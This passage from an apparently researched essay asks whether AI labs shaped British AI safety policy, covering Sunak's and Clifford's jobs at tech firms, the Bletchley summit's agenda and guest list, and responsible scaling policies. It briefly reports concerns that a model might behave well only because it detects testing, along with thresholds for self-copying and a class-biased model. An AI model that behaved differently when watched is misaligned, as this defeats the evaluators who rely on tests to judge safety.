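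Microsoft had far more business with the state. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Sunak's Microsoft job puts government spending under its latest agreement with the company at £1.4 billion a year, and records that in November 2023 Sunak announced a £2.5 billion Microsoft investment in Britain. The committee again found no decision that he could reasonably appear to have taken with the job in mind. One law from his time in office could hurt Microsoft by giving the competition authority new powers over large technology companies.

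This test concerns favours to one company. The disputed British policy, voluntary testing without a licence, applied to every lab. ACOBA acknowledged that some of Sunak's policies could seem to benefit a company such as Anthropic, but it gave weight to how they covered the whole sector. Its finding is good evidence against the claim that Sunak traded a decision for a job, but it was not meant to establish whether the industry as a whole had influenced him.

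One entry in the Microsoft letter bears on that wider question. The Cabinet Office recorded a meeting with OpenAI on 13 February 2023 about using AI in public services, at which the company demonstrated a model. Ten weeks later Sunak announced a taskforce whose original purpose included putting such models into public services. The meeting is evidence that OpenAI had early access to the government, and its subject matches that part of the taskforce's purpose. The record does not show that the meeting persuaded anyone, and the meeting has no obvious connection with the later turn towards safety.

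ACOBA was more worried about Sunak's future contact with the government. It thought any contact he made for either company would inevitably look like lobbying. It told him not to initiate contact on their behalf, lobby, or advise them on government contracts. He could advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and only where this did not conflict with his time as prime minister. These conditions lasted two years from the day he left office, so they expired in July 2026, about nine months after the jobs became public. The ban on using privileged information has no end date, and as an MP he is still subject to Parliament's ban on paid lobbying.

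Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff, had already joined Anthropic's external affairs team. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) in his case records that he answered an advertisement for the job and had attended the May 2023 meeting as an observer without speaking. His conditions were stricter, barring him from any engagement with the government on Anthropic's behalf for two years after he left it, although the committee would not object to contact that the government initiated.

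That allowance may matter more than the prohibitions, because a rule against approaching ministers has little effect when ministers make the contact. *Rishi Sunak is giving advice to CEOs on AI* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Labour government was "regularly in touch" with Sunak. Nothing suggests that they discussed Anthropic's business.

ACOBA closed on 12 October 2025, days after it published the letters on Sunak. Barber notes in *Rishi Sunak takes on paid adviser roles at Microsoft and AI firm* that critics had long called ACOBA "toothless".

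### Clifford's move to Anthropic

Clifford stepped down as the prime minister's adviser in 2025 but still chaired ARIA. On 2 September 2026 it became public that he was joining Anthropic as managing director for international affairs. The Stack reported that he would lead the company's work with governments outside North America, in a policy and global affairs team of 70. He planned to continue chairing ARIA while at Anthropic.

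Officials had known of Clifford's plans for a month. In a letter to MPs on 18 September, the science minister, Chris McDonald, said that officials learned of the plans on 31 July and assessed the conflict of interest, and that the department's interim permanent secretary agreed safeguards in August (McDonald, 2026). Clifford would withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and the company was to gain no advantage from what he learned at ARIA.

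Anthropic defended the arrangement on the day of the announcement, arguing that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided on procurement and on spending within programmes (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). But The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* cites a Sifted report that ARIA was an Anthropic customer, with a commercial licence like those it held with other AI providers.

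Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called it "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter of 4 September 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance*. She asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by recusal.

Clifford resigned two days later and announced it on 7 September, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, but he insisted that nobody had asked him to go. Liam Byrne, the chair of the Business and Trade Committee, still wanted to see the conflict assessments. In the committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he also asked whether ministers would review the rules on moves between senior policy roles and large technology companies.

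McDonald's letter set the end of Clifford's transition at 6 November, two months after he resigned. Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, gives the same date from Clifford's statement and adds that the business secretary had asked him to stay while the government looked for a successor. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, wrote that he would stay for six months.

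For those two months McDonald announced tighter safeguards. Clifford had to withdraw from any decision that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly through the decision's effect on the wider AI sector. He could not use his position as chair to help the company's fundraising or public profile. ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight and could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic while he remained chair.

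The ban on partnerships goes further than recusal. When a chair recuses himself, his colleagues can still make the decision. Under the ban, nobody at ARIA could agree a partnership with Anthropic, however good the terms. McDonald did not directly answer Onwurah's question about recusal, but by imposing the ban his department accepted that Clifford's recusal was not enough.

A conflict closer to model testing received less attention. Clifford had been vice-chair of the advisory board of the institute, which tests Anthropic's models, and the public record does not show whether he still held that post when he joined the company. In February 2025 the department described his membership as "ongoing". ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026), dated 9 January, still listed him as vice-chair, but it also listed the adviser's post he had already left, so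 the entry may have been out of date. In June 2026 the institute's website named only one board member, Bengio. Neither Onwurah nor Byrne asked about the board in their letters, and McDonald did not mention it.

If Clifford was still a member in August 2026, the department agreed safeguards for his role at a research funder but disclosed none for his role at the body that examines his new employer's products. If he had already left, the government could have cleared up the doubt by saying so.

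### What a later job can show about earlier decisions

The hope of a job that began in 2026 could have influenced a decision in 2023 only if Clifford or Sunak had expected at the time that a lab might hire him, had thought that a tougher policy would hurt his chances, and had softened the policy for that reason. Nobody has produced good evidence of this, such as a conversation about work while he was still in government or a proposal that he weakened soon after one. Anthropic was only two years old at the time of the summit, and Sunak did not need the money.

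The hiring itself is weak evidence that labs reward lenient officials, because a lab also has reasons to hire strict ones. After three years of working on AI, an official who fought for licensing and lost would know as well as one who opposed it which ministers matter, how the Treasury thinks and what Parliament will accept. Either could help a lab understand Whitehall. The labs' choices would suggest a reward only if they consistently passed over officials who had supported licensing. Three appointments from the circle around one prime minister are too few to establish such a pattern, especially without a list of the people Anthropic considered and turned down.

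The critics have a stronger argument about future decisions. Darling describes Clifford as the latest in a "great brain drain" to the labs and calls the effect a soft corruption of public life. The Next Web repeats the Guardian's list of similar moves, which includes George Osborne, the former chancellor, at OpenAI, and Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister, at Meta until 2025. An official who sees where a career in AI policy may lead could become a little more reluctant to antagonise a company that might employ her in five years. This could happen without anyone promising her a job, and she might not notice it.

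Clifford's defenders can point out that nobody has alleged he did anything improper, and The Next Web, which is critical of the arrangement, says there is no evidence that he did. ACOBA likewise found no sign that Sunak had acted in expectation of a job. This is a good defence of the two men's conduct in office, but it does not answer Darling's argument, which does not depend on misconduct. Darling, however, does not identify a decision on testing or legislation that came out differently because an official was thinking about a job. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the hiring counts as deliberate action by the industry, but its supposed effect on policy remains a conjecture.

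Darling spends much of the article on a separate complaint, that British start-ups must now compete for public contracts with a lobbyist who has every senior politician's phone number. ARIA's chair could also see confidential information about young companies that Anthropic might want to buy. These are serious objections to his staying at ARIA, but they have little to do with how Britain came to test models.

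In 2023, Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, told the Guardian that a person who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy into a private company can weaken the state's position when it later wants to argue for caution, according to The Next Web. This objection applies whatever the person's motives. Clifford's new job covers every country outside North America, including Britain. Even if he never reveals a confidential document, he knows how British ministers weigh safety against investment, and that knowledge would be useful to Anthropic the next time ministers ask the company for something it would rather not give.

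## Who shaped the agenda and guest list at Bletchley Park

In 2023 Sunak chose Clifford as one of two people to prepare the Bletchley Park summit for the government. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations complained that large technology companies dominated the event and that its agenda focused on remote dangers. The heads of three labs had discussed AI with Sunak before he publicly announced the summit.

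### The Downing Street meeting of May 2023

Sunak and Chloe Smith, then the technology secretary, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on 24 May. According to their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and voluntary measures the labs were considering. The lab heads agreed to work closely with the taskforce. Two days later Sunak met Sundar Pichai, who ran Google's parent company. The UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) records that they talked about growth in the industry.

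The prime minister's private meeting with three AI companies is one of the most obvious places to look for industry capture. They discussed extinction and voluntary measures, and five months later he held a summit on extreme risks that ended in voluntary promises.

TIME's later account, *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), suggests that Sunak did more of the steering. The meeting began with polite talk about the economy, until Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told the magazine that he wanted to know why the three had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to the summit and obtained a promise of early access to their models.

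One detail is out of order, because the Center for AI Safety did not publish that declaration until 30 May, six days after the meeting. The lab heads may have signed it earlier and Sunak may have known, or the magazine's sources may have merged two conversations after 20 months. If the account is right in outline, Sunak raised extinction himself, so the labs did not talk him into worrying about it that afternoon. But he was asking about a warning they had signed. They had publicly helped to make extinction an issue that prime ministers discussed, alongside many academics who had no AI models to sell.

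### How the summit came to be about "frontier AI"

Sunak announced the summit in June. The UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations*, dated 10 August, named Clifford and Jonathan Black as his representatives. Black had been Britain's chief negotiator at G7 and G20 meetings and a deputy national security adviser, and was at Oxford on leave from the civil service. The announcement described Clifford as one of the only people from the private sector to hold this kind of diplomatic post.

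The same announcement described the event as the first global AI safety summit focused on "frontier systems". Clifford later told MPs that he had arrived in the department about ten weeks before 8 November, which would be the end of August. The summit's focus had therefore narrowed before he began working on it full-time, though he could have advised ministers earlier.

On 4 September ministers published five objectives:

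- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action
- a process for international collaboration
- measures that individual organisations should take
- areas for joint research, including the evaluation of models
- a demonstration of how safe AI could do good around the world

Clifford and Black began formal talks with other countries and the leading labs that same week. If the labs influenced the objectives, they probably did so through earlier, less formal contact. The May meeting is the only well-documented example of such contact.

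The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, gave priority to misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and to loss of control over advanced systems. It left bias, misinformation and mass automation to domestic policy and existing international bodies, on the grounds that the summit should not duplicate their work.

Much of this narrowing came from the word "frontier", which was new to the government. In April ministers had named their taskforce after foundation models, a term from Stanford University. In early July Anderljung and a large group of co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards for the most capable models and discussed licensing them. The group included academics and think-tank researchers, as well as staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Leung, one of the co-authors from OpenAI, joined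 the taskforce that autumn. Later in July Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. According to Cuéllar's *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023), its purpose was to share safety information and improve practice. Ministers were using the word "frontier" by August, and in September they added it to the taskforce's name.

The British government also borrowed wording from the forum's definition of frontier models, and acknowledged that it had built on definitions from companies and civil society. The forum defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. The British definition covered highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed" the capabilities of today's most advanced models.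 The addition of "match" mattered because the forum's definition, read literally, excluded every model then on sale, while the British one included the best of them.

This is good evidence that ministers took their vocabulary from a circle in which the labs and the safety community overlapped, but poor evidence that the labs imposed the word for their own benefit. The definition singles out their products for scrutiny, and vocabulary can spread without lobbying. In ChinaTalk's interview *Matt Clifford*, Clifford recalled visiting the Beijing Academy of AI, whose list of risks closely resembled one from an effective altruism forum. He did not know how far one had caused the other, and the resemblance does not show that American labs had captured the academy. The choice of word still affected the agenda, because a summit that defines its subject by capability has little reason to discuss a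 crude program that sorts job applicants.

### Who was in the room

The organisers planned for about 100 participants. Clifford attributed this to the small venue and the wish for a focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The UK government's list of confirmed participants names 120 organisations besides the British government, but no individuals.

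| Group on the official list | Organisations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | Royal Society, AI Now Institute, Open Philanthropy |
| Industry and related bodies | 40 | OpenAI, Tencent, techUK |
| Foreign governments | 27 | United States, China, Kenya |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | United Nations, European Commission |

UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that companies and their trade bodies made up a third of the guest list, and that half of those had American headquarters. The categories are rough, since ARIA, which Clifford chaired, appears under academia and civil society, while Apollo Research, a partner of the taskforce, appears among the companies.

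The 46 academic and civil society bodies were more varied than the critics implied. At least seven belonged to the safety community, among them the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. At least six others were better known for work on discrimination, rights or corporate power, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute. The list included no trade unions, which was its most obvious gap.

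A count of organisations also weights them equally, although the programme gave some a larger role. The first day included a broad range of guests. For the second, Clifford said in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), the organisers drew up a separate invitation list of nine developers. Seven had already made voluntary safety promises to the White House. The other two were Elon Musk's xAI and Mistral, a French start-up invited to represent open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. The nine met Sunak and a group of like-minded governments, and agreed to let governments test new models before release. China's minister spent the day in a parallel meeting on a scientific report.

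Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wrote that only "select civil society groups", including Carnegie, attended the final closed session. *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes Vidushi Marda of the non-profit REAL ML as saying that most of the important decisions were "pretty opaque to us", even for delegates in the room.

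The nine developers had a practical reason to attend that meeting, because only a company that builds models can promise to submit them for testing. That doesn't explain why a union representing workers hired and fired using software could not attend on the first day, when delegates discussed risks to society.

The most explicit claim of influence over the summit comes from Carnegie, a think tank. Cuéllar wrote that its staff worked with the British government behind the scenes, helped to sketch the idea of an AI institute and argued for an international commitment to test models before release. Think tanks have reason to exaggerate their influence, and other people had proposed state testing months earlier. But if the claim is even partly true, ministers could have reached the summit's main results through advice from outside the industry.

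### The open letter and the Fringe

Connected by Data, a campaign for public influence over data and AI, wrote the open letter of 30 October with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights charity. Cantwell-Corn, in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, lists Amnesty International, Liberty and the main American and European union federations among more than 100 signatories. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* also lists Tabitha Goldstaub, former chair of the AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, both from advisory bodies that ministers had recently closed.

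The letter called the summit a closed event that focused on speculative risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". The harms it cited were people losing their jobs or being refused fair loan terms because of an algorithm, discredited predictive policing, and large companies squeezing out small businesses and artists. It asked for a wide range of expertise, and for the communities most exposed to harm to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", at the summit and afterwards. It neither asked Sunak to cancel the event nor proposed a particular law.

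Two of the letter's supporters, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, were also on the guest list. This weakens the claim that the organisers shut out their critics, but a handful of invitations is consistent with the letter's complaint of selective and limited involvement.

Ministers could point to broad consultation, since the UK government's summary of its preparations reports 24 wider events, with partners including the Royal Society, the British Academy and the Alan Turing Institute. However, the four official workshops ran from 11 to 25 October, at least five weeks after the objectives were published, so they could influence the programme but not the scope.

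The programme seems to have widened to include nearer-term risks, as critics wanted, whether or not they caused the change. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told Perrigo that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation". She also said that the summit appeared to have added nearer-term risks late in the process, and she welcomed this. One session covered risks to society, including bias.

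People the summit had no room for could attend the AI Fringe, a series of public events in London and elsewhere from 30 October to 3 November. The Fringe was separate from the summit and had no ministers taking part who could make commitments. It was not purely a protest, since the editors of its report came from Faculty and the communications firm Milltown Partners as well as Connected by Data and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The report's civil society chapter went further than the open letter, arguing that voluntary codes like those the summit had encouraged did not make companies put safety first, and calling for an Act of Parliament that would let regulators demand information and enforce their decisions. The Fringe also let a citizens' jury, the People's Panel on AI, review the summit's results.

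### Does talk of extinction serve the companies?

Behind the letter is a longer argument, which critics seldom set out in full. As an argument for capture it has four premises:

- AI is already harming people.
- Officials have limited time and money, so attention to extinction comes at the expense of those harms.
- Large AI companies gain from that change of priorities.
- The companies helped to bring the change about, and meant to.

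The letter's complaint could be right even if the companies had done nothing, because it requires only that the harms are real and that officials neglected them.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI already causes harm. Clifford told MPs that the taskforce itself had shown delegates a model that gave less ambitious advice when it detected cues that the user was working class.

The claim that worry about extinction draws attention away from these harms has a precedent in cybersecurity. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the summit's first day and on the whole admired the event. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he recalled that governments once worried, in good faith, about a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, while paying too little attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal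 data every day.

At the hearing on 8 November, MPs pointed out that British public bodies had issued only six reports under a voluntary standard for disclosing their use of algorithms, more than a year after the standard began. Emran Mian, the department's director general for digital technologies, could not tell them whether the Electoral Commission had the powers it needed against deepfakes. He insisted that the press had "massively oversold" the split between present and existential risks.

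None of this shows that one concern displaced the other. Ministers had decided in March, before the turn towards safety, to leave everyday uses of AI to existing regulators. A government with enough will and staff can attend to both concerns, as the United States did. President Biden's order of 30 October required developers to report on potentially dangerous models, and the planned American institute was to test models and advise regulators on discrimination.

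Clifford told MPs that safety work should happen "at the model layer" and that the white paper's message to everyone not building a very capable general-purpose model was to "go to the races". On this view, the close attention to a few labs helped justify sparing everyone else new rules. But most of the harms in the open letter arise when one of those others, such as an employer, a lender or a police force, uses a system. Clifford's explanation therefore supports the critics better than most of their own arguments do. The policy does involve a trade-off, although those who benefit include small businesses that build on the labs' models, which Clifford said he wanted to protect.

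It is less clear that large AI companies gain from fear of extinction. They might, if it makes them look like the only people competent to advise or leads to rules that only they can afford. Some participants in the government's workshops warned of the second outcome and called it regulatory capture. But people who believe a product could end humanity usually want to stop its maker, as the Pause AI protesters outside the gates did. The fear helps a lab only if the government responds mildly. Meta evidently saw no advantage in it. Martin reports that the company arrived "in force" to argue that the dangers were modest, sending Nick Clegg and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun.

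The lab heads deliberately signed the statement on extinction and met Sunak, but no document or witness suggests that they did either to draw ministers' attention away from bias or employment. On present evidence, a charge of capture by distraction therefore fails the intent part of Carpenter and Moss's test. This does not affect the letter's complaint about neglect.

### What the organisers and their defenders say

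Clifford told MPs that he disagreed with commentators who saw regulatory capture. He said the summit's principle was that "if you are building something unusually powerful you should face unusual scrutiny", and that the burden fell on very large corporations. This is a good answer to Stigler's worry about barriers to small firms, but not to the objection that the scrutiny was too weak. Clifford conceded in the same session that the companies could in theory abandon their promises the next day.

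Defenders also say that a narrow agenda made it possible to bring the United States and China together. Inviting China was politically difficult for Sunak. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) recounts that his predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to ask him to reconsider. Clifford said in the ChinaTalk interview that the organisers always expected the global part of the agreement to be "thin", and that Beijing proved more willing than they had feared. China was not a member of the bodies to which Britain referred the other risks, such as the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe, so a summit on frontier AI filled a gap.

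But the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed along with 27 other countries, mentioned harms to society as well as catastrophe. China's signature apparently depended more on keeping the text general than on leaving out the subject of bias. Diplomacy therefore explains why Britain wanted a short agenda better than it explains which subjects Britain dropped.

Independent scientists also feared losing control of AI, so the labs' influence isn't needed to explain that fear. Bengio was one, and Martin credits Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, with making the case most powerfully before the summit. Academics were not unanimous, however, and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute argued that limited supplies of energy and water made such risks less plausible. Ministers had respectable academic advice on both sides and chose to give more room to the more alarming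 view, which is reasonable if a small chance of catastrophe deserves attention.

The companies also did not get everything they might have wanted. They faced a demand for outside testing, sat beside Chinese competitors and open-source rivals, and heard presentations on biases in their models. In the same weeks Parliament completed the Online Safety Act, which Clifford said various people in big technology companies "were not thrilled about". Nobody has published what the labs asked for on the agenda, so it is unclear how much of it they failed to get.

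Sunak also had reasons of his own. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, written before the event for the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies Whitehall, Gill (2023) noted complaints about the summit's "narrow cast list" and "doom-laden focus". Gill suggested that Sunak, with perhaps a year left in office, might see AI as his best chance of a legacy, but thought he should also be taken at his word that the subject mattered. Sunak was short of time, had a small venue and wanted agreement, so he could have arrived at much the same agenda without prompting from a lab.

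In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (2023), Gill judged that the summit had achieved its aims, "albeit narrow ones". He was harsher about Sunak's public interview with Musk on the evening of 2 November, in which Sunak let Musk's predictions go unchallenged and sought his approval for inviting China. An academic quoted by the University of Oxford (2023) called the interview a mistake and said that technology executives' financial interests disqualified them from regulating themselves. The interview could not have altered the agenda, because the delegates had already finished their work, but it is the clearest public example from the summit of the deference to status that Kwak describes.

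## How closely British policy followed the labs' own proposals

On 27 October 2023, five days before the summit opened, the British government published a list of safety practices for frontier labs. The first item closely resembled a policy that Anthropic had introduced five weeks earlier. Critics who think Britain adopted the labs' preferred form of oversight can point to several such resemblances. Their significance depends on the order in which the main documents appeared, who wrote them, what the writers proposed, and who would have decided whether a model was safe.

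### The research papers of May and July 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) made a detailed case for testing models for catastrophic dangers. Of its 21 authors, ten worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The other eight came from universities and research groups, and included Bengio and Christiano, who joined the taskforce's advisory board that September.

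The labs proposed testing whether a model could do great harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a weapon, and whether it was inclined to do so. A lab's own staff would run tests, outside researchers would get access to the model, and independent auditors would assess it. The results would inform decisions about training, release and security.

The developer would make those decisions, at least at first. But Shevlane and colleagues also raised possibilities that Britain has never taken up. They wrote that policymakers could require outside audits of highly capable models and build the tests into the rules for releasing models. In a mature system, they suggested, a lab might need approval from an auditor or regulator before it began a risky training run. They also warned that people might trust the tests too much, since a model that could tell it was being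 tested might behave well for that reason alone.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), published in July, addressed the law more directly. Eight of its 24 authors worked at AI companies: four at OpenAI, two at Google DeepMind, one at Microsoft and one at Cohere For AI, the research arm of a Canadian developer. A ninth was a contractor for OpenAI while working on the paper. The rest came mainly from think tanks and universities.

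Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. Governments would need safety standards, a way to see what the labs were doing, and a way to make them comply. To secure compliance, governments could offer voluntary certificates, impose fines or, most strictly, require a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps another to train one. Under a licence, an official would decide whether the model was safe enough. The group thought licensing was justified only for the most dangerous activities, and feared it would be excessive for the models of 2023. They also suggested subsidies so that smaller firms could afford to comply.

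Researchers employed by the labs were publicly discussing binding rules months before Sunak declined to introduce any, but this does not mean the labs were asking for them. The second paper carried a notice that its authors did not necessarily endorse all of it and that their employers did not necessarily endorse any of it.

### How a responsible scaling policy turns a test into a decision

Neither paper specified in detail what a lab should do after a bad test result. A responsible scaling policy is a lab's attempt to decide this in advance. "Scaling" here means making models more capable, mainly by using more computing power to train them.

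ARC Evals, the testing group founded within Christiano's charity, developed the idea of responsible scaling policies. It published its account, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, on 26 September 2023, and the account now appears under the group's later name, METR. It says a good policy has five parts: limits on dangerous capabilities, protections to match, evaluations that give early warning, a response if the protections fall behind, and a way for outsiders to check that the lab keeps its commitments. ARC Evals credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and thanked Karnofsky for help with the framing.

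Anthropic had adopted the first such policy a week earlier. Its policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs (Anthropic 2023). Anthropic put Claude 2 at the second level, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but pose no real risk of catastrophe. A model would reach the third level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Testers had to count anything the model could do after extra training that cost less than 1% of the original training, because someone who stole the model could afford that much.

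From there the procedure ran as follows:

1. The lab tests a model each time its "effective compute" has grown fourfold, and also every three months. Effective compute is a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power.
2. If a test gives a warning and the lab already has the security measures for the next level, it switches them on and carries on training.
3. If it lacks those measures, it pauses training and investigates.
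4. If the warning was a false alarm, the lab writes better tests, updates the policy and resumes.
5. If the model really is close to the next level, training stays paused until the lab has defined that level and put its security measures in place.
6. If the model has already passed the level, the lab locks it away at once, and senior executives consider deleting it.

In addition, a third-level model could be released only after leading specialists had spent dozens of hours on each subject trying and failing to get seriously dangerous help from it.

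Anthropic designed the tests to give early warning, with a sixfold margin in effective compute. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model becomes dangerous at 600 units. The tests should then give a warning from 100 units. In the worst case, the lab tests at 99 units, finds nothing, and tests again after a fourfold increase, at 396. That test gives a warning about a third below the danger level. If the lab had waited for a tenfold increase, the next test would have come at 990 units, well past the danger level. The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on knowing roughly how much compute makes a model dangerous. Anthropic admitted that nobody could yet set a true upper limit on a model's capabilities.

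Anthropic made every decision in this sequence. Its staff ran the tests and judged whether an alarm was false, and its board could change the policy after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. Outsiders could read the policy and complain if Anthropic broke it.

People in the safety community disagreed about whether responsible scaling policies were progress. *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?*, a page on the discussion site LessWrong, records that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called them "pauses done right". Others objected that they reduced the pressure for regulation and amounted to a promissory note. Some readers raised a similar concern with ARC Evals, which revised its page on 26 October to stress that it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation "now or in the future". The British government published its list the next day.

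### The government's list of October 2023

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes nine practices. It lists no individual authors but acknowledges contributions from groups and people including the Alignment Research Center, the Centre for the Governance of AI, RAND and the Future of Life Institute, as well as the Ada Lovelace Institute and four academics from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Officials showed the document to the labs before publishing it.

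Six of the nine practices covered subjects on which leading companies had made promises to the White House in July, including outside testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated material. Officials added two more, on monitoring misuse and auditing training data, because they thought the July promises did not go far enough. The remaining practice, listed first in the document, was "responsible capability scaling".

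Under that heading officials set out seven steps, five of which match the five parts of ARC Evals' scheme. They called its limits "risk thresholds" and its protections "mitigations", and their version of the response still included preparing to pause. The other two steps, adapting safeguards to each stage of a model's use and sharing risk assessments with governments and other labs, had no direct counterpart in the scheme.

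The dates complicate the apparent conclusion that ministers copied ARC Evals or Anthropic. ARC Evals' September page refers to a speech in which Donelan had already discussed responsible scaling. Anthropic wrote that it had designed its policy in the spirit of ARC Evals' framework and of "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the United States. Within a few weeks, a minister, a charity and a lab were all promoting the same idea. According to AJ Bell's *UK tech secretary aims for deal over AI safety 'smoke alarm'*, Donelan hoped before the summit that companies would reach some agreement on it.

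The idea may well have reached ministers through the taskforce, which had announced Christiano as an adviser and ARC Evals as a partner on 7 September. No published record shows who first suggested it to Donelan. But Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework, so if ministers did borrow it, it was an idea that Anthropic had also taken from the safety community.

On several points officials asked for more than the labs had promised. They wanted outside testers to have enough time, the ability to retrain a model, and access to versions without safeguards. They also wanted labs to explain to governments before a training run why its risks were acceptable, and to tell them when a model crossed a threshold. Outsiders would help set the thresholds.

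The practices were voluntary, however. Officials wrote that they were not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", and that the labs would be best placed to judge which practices applied to them. The labs would also still decide whether their own models were safe.

Donelan had asked companies in September to publish their own policies in the nine areas. The UK government listed seven that did so: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The same seven had made the promises to the White House. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* described responsible capability scaling as something that several companies were "already putting into action". That was a fair description of Anthropic, the keenest lab. Although responsible capability scaling was the most novel item on the list, Anthropic had already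 offered most of what the government asked for under it.

### The promises made at Seoul and their later revision

The British and South Korean governments held the next summit in Seoul in May 2024 and announced that 16 companies had agreed to the same promises. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), names the companies but no authors. Each company promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable, check whether its models had crossed them, and explain what it would do if they had. In the extreme case, it would not develop or release the model.

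The companies would set the thresholds and do the checking. They were to take advice from trusted parties, including their "home governments as appropriate", defined as the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters. None of the 16 companies had its headquarters in Britain. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American parent, Google, signed. Britain had therefore helped to launch promises that gave its own government no definite part in setting the thresholds, although a company could choose to consult it.

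*Common Elements*, by METR (formerly ARC Evals), identified three developers whose detailed published policies contained the main elements of the Seoul promises: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The promises extended this practice to companies that had not yet adopted it, including ones in China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. This had some value because a lab with a strict policy is at a disadvantage if its rivals have none. But the three labs central to Britain's testing policy gave up little by signing, because they already had such policies. Meta also signed, although it had argued at Bletchley that the dangers were modest.

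The labs have since rewritten their policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic made small revisions in March and May 2025 and a large one on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy had committed the company to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. The new policy dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

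In exchange, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports, a public plan for improving safety, and outside review. The person who led the rewrite argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. TheZvi countered in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had given up firm barriers and would now release models whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. Anthropic updated the policy again in April and May.

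ARC Evals had anticipated the difficulty in 2023. It advised that a lab might include an exception for when reckless rivals made a pause pointless, but that the lab should first campaign hard for regulation and, when using the exception, say openly that its own work was no longer safe. Ministers had encouraged labs to write promises of this kind, and Anthropic, which wrote the first one, withdrew its central term without needing anyone's permission. Sunak had objected to labs "marking their own homework", and by that standard published thresholds were always the weakest part of the policy. Testing by the institute at least lets someone outside the lab examine the model.

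### What each group asked for and what Britain adopted

The table compares six policy instruments, from mildest to most severe, as things stood after the Seoul summit. The columns are simplified, since neither the labs nor their critics agreed among themselves.

| Instrument | Labs | Safety community | Other civil society | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by the state | Promised early access | In favour; ARC Evals helped the taskforce | Wanted more attention to present harms | Yes, with the lab's consent |
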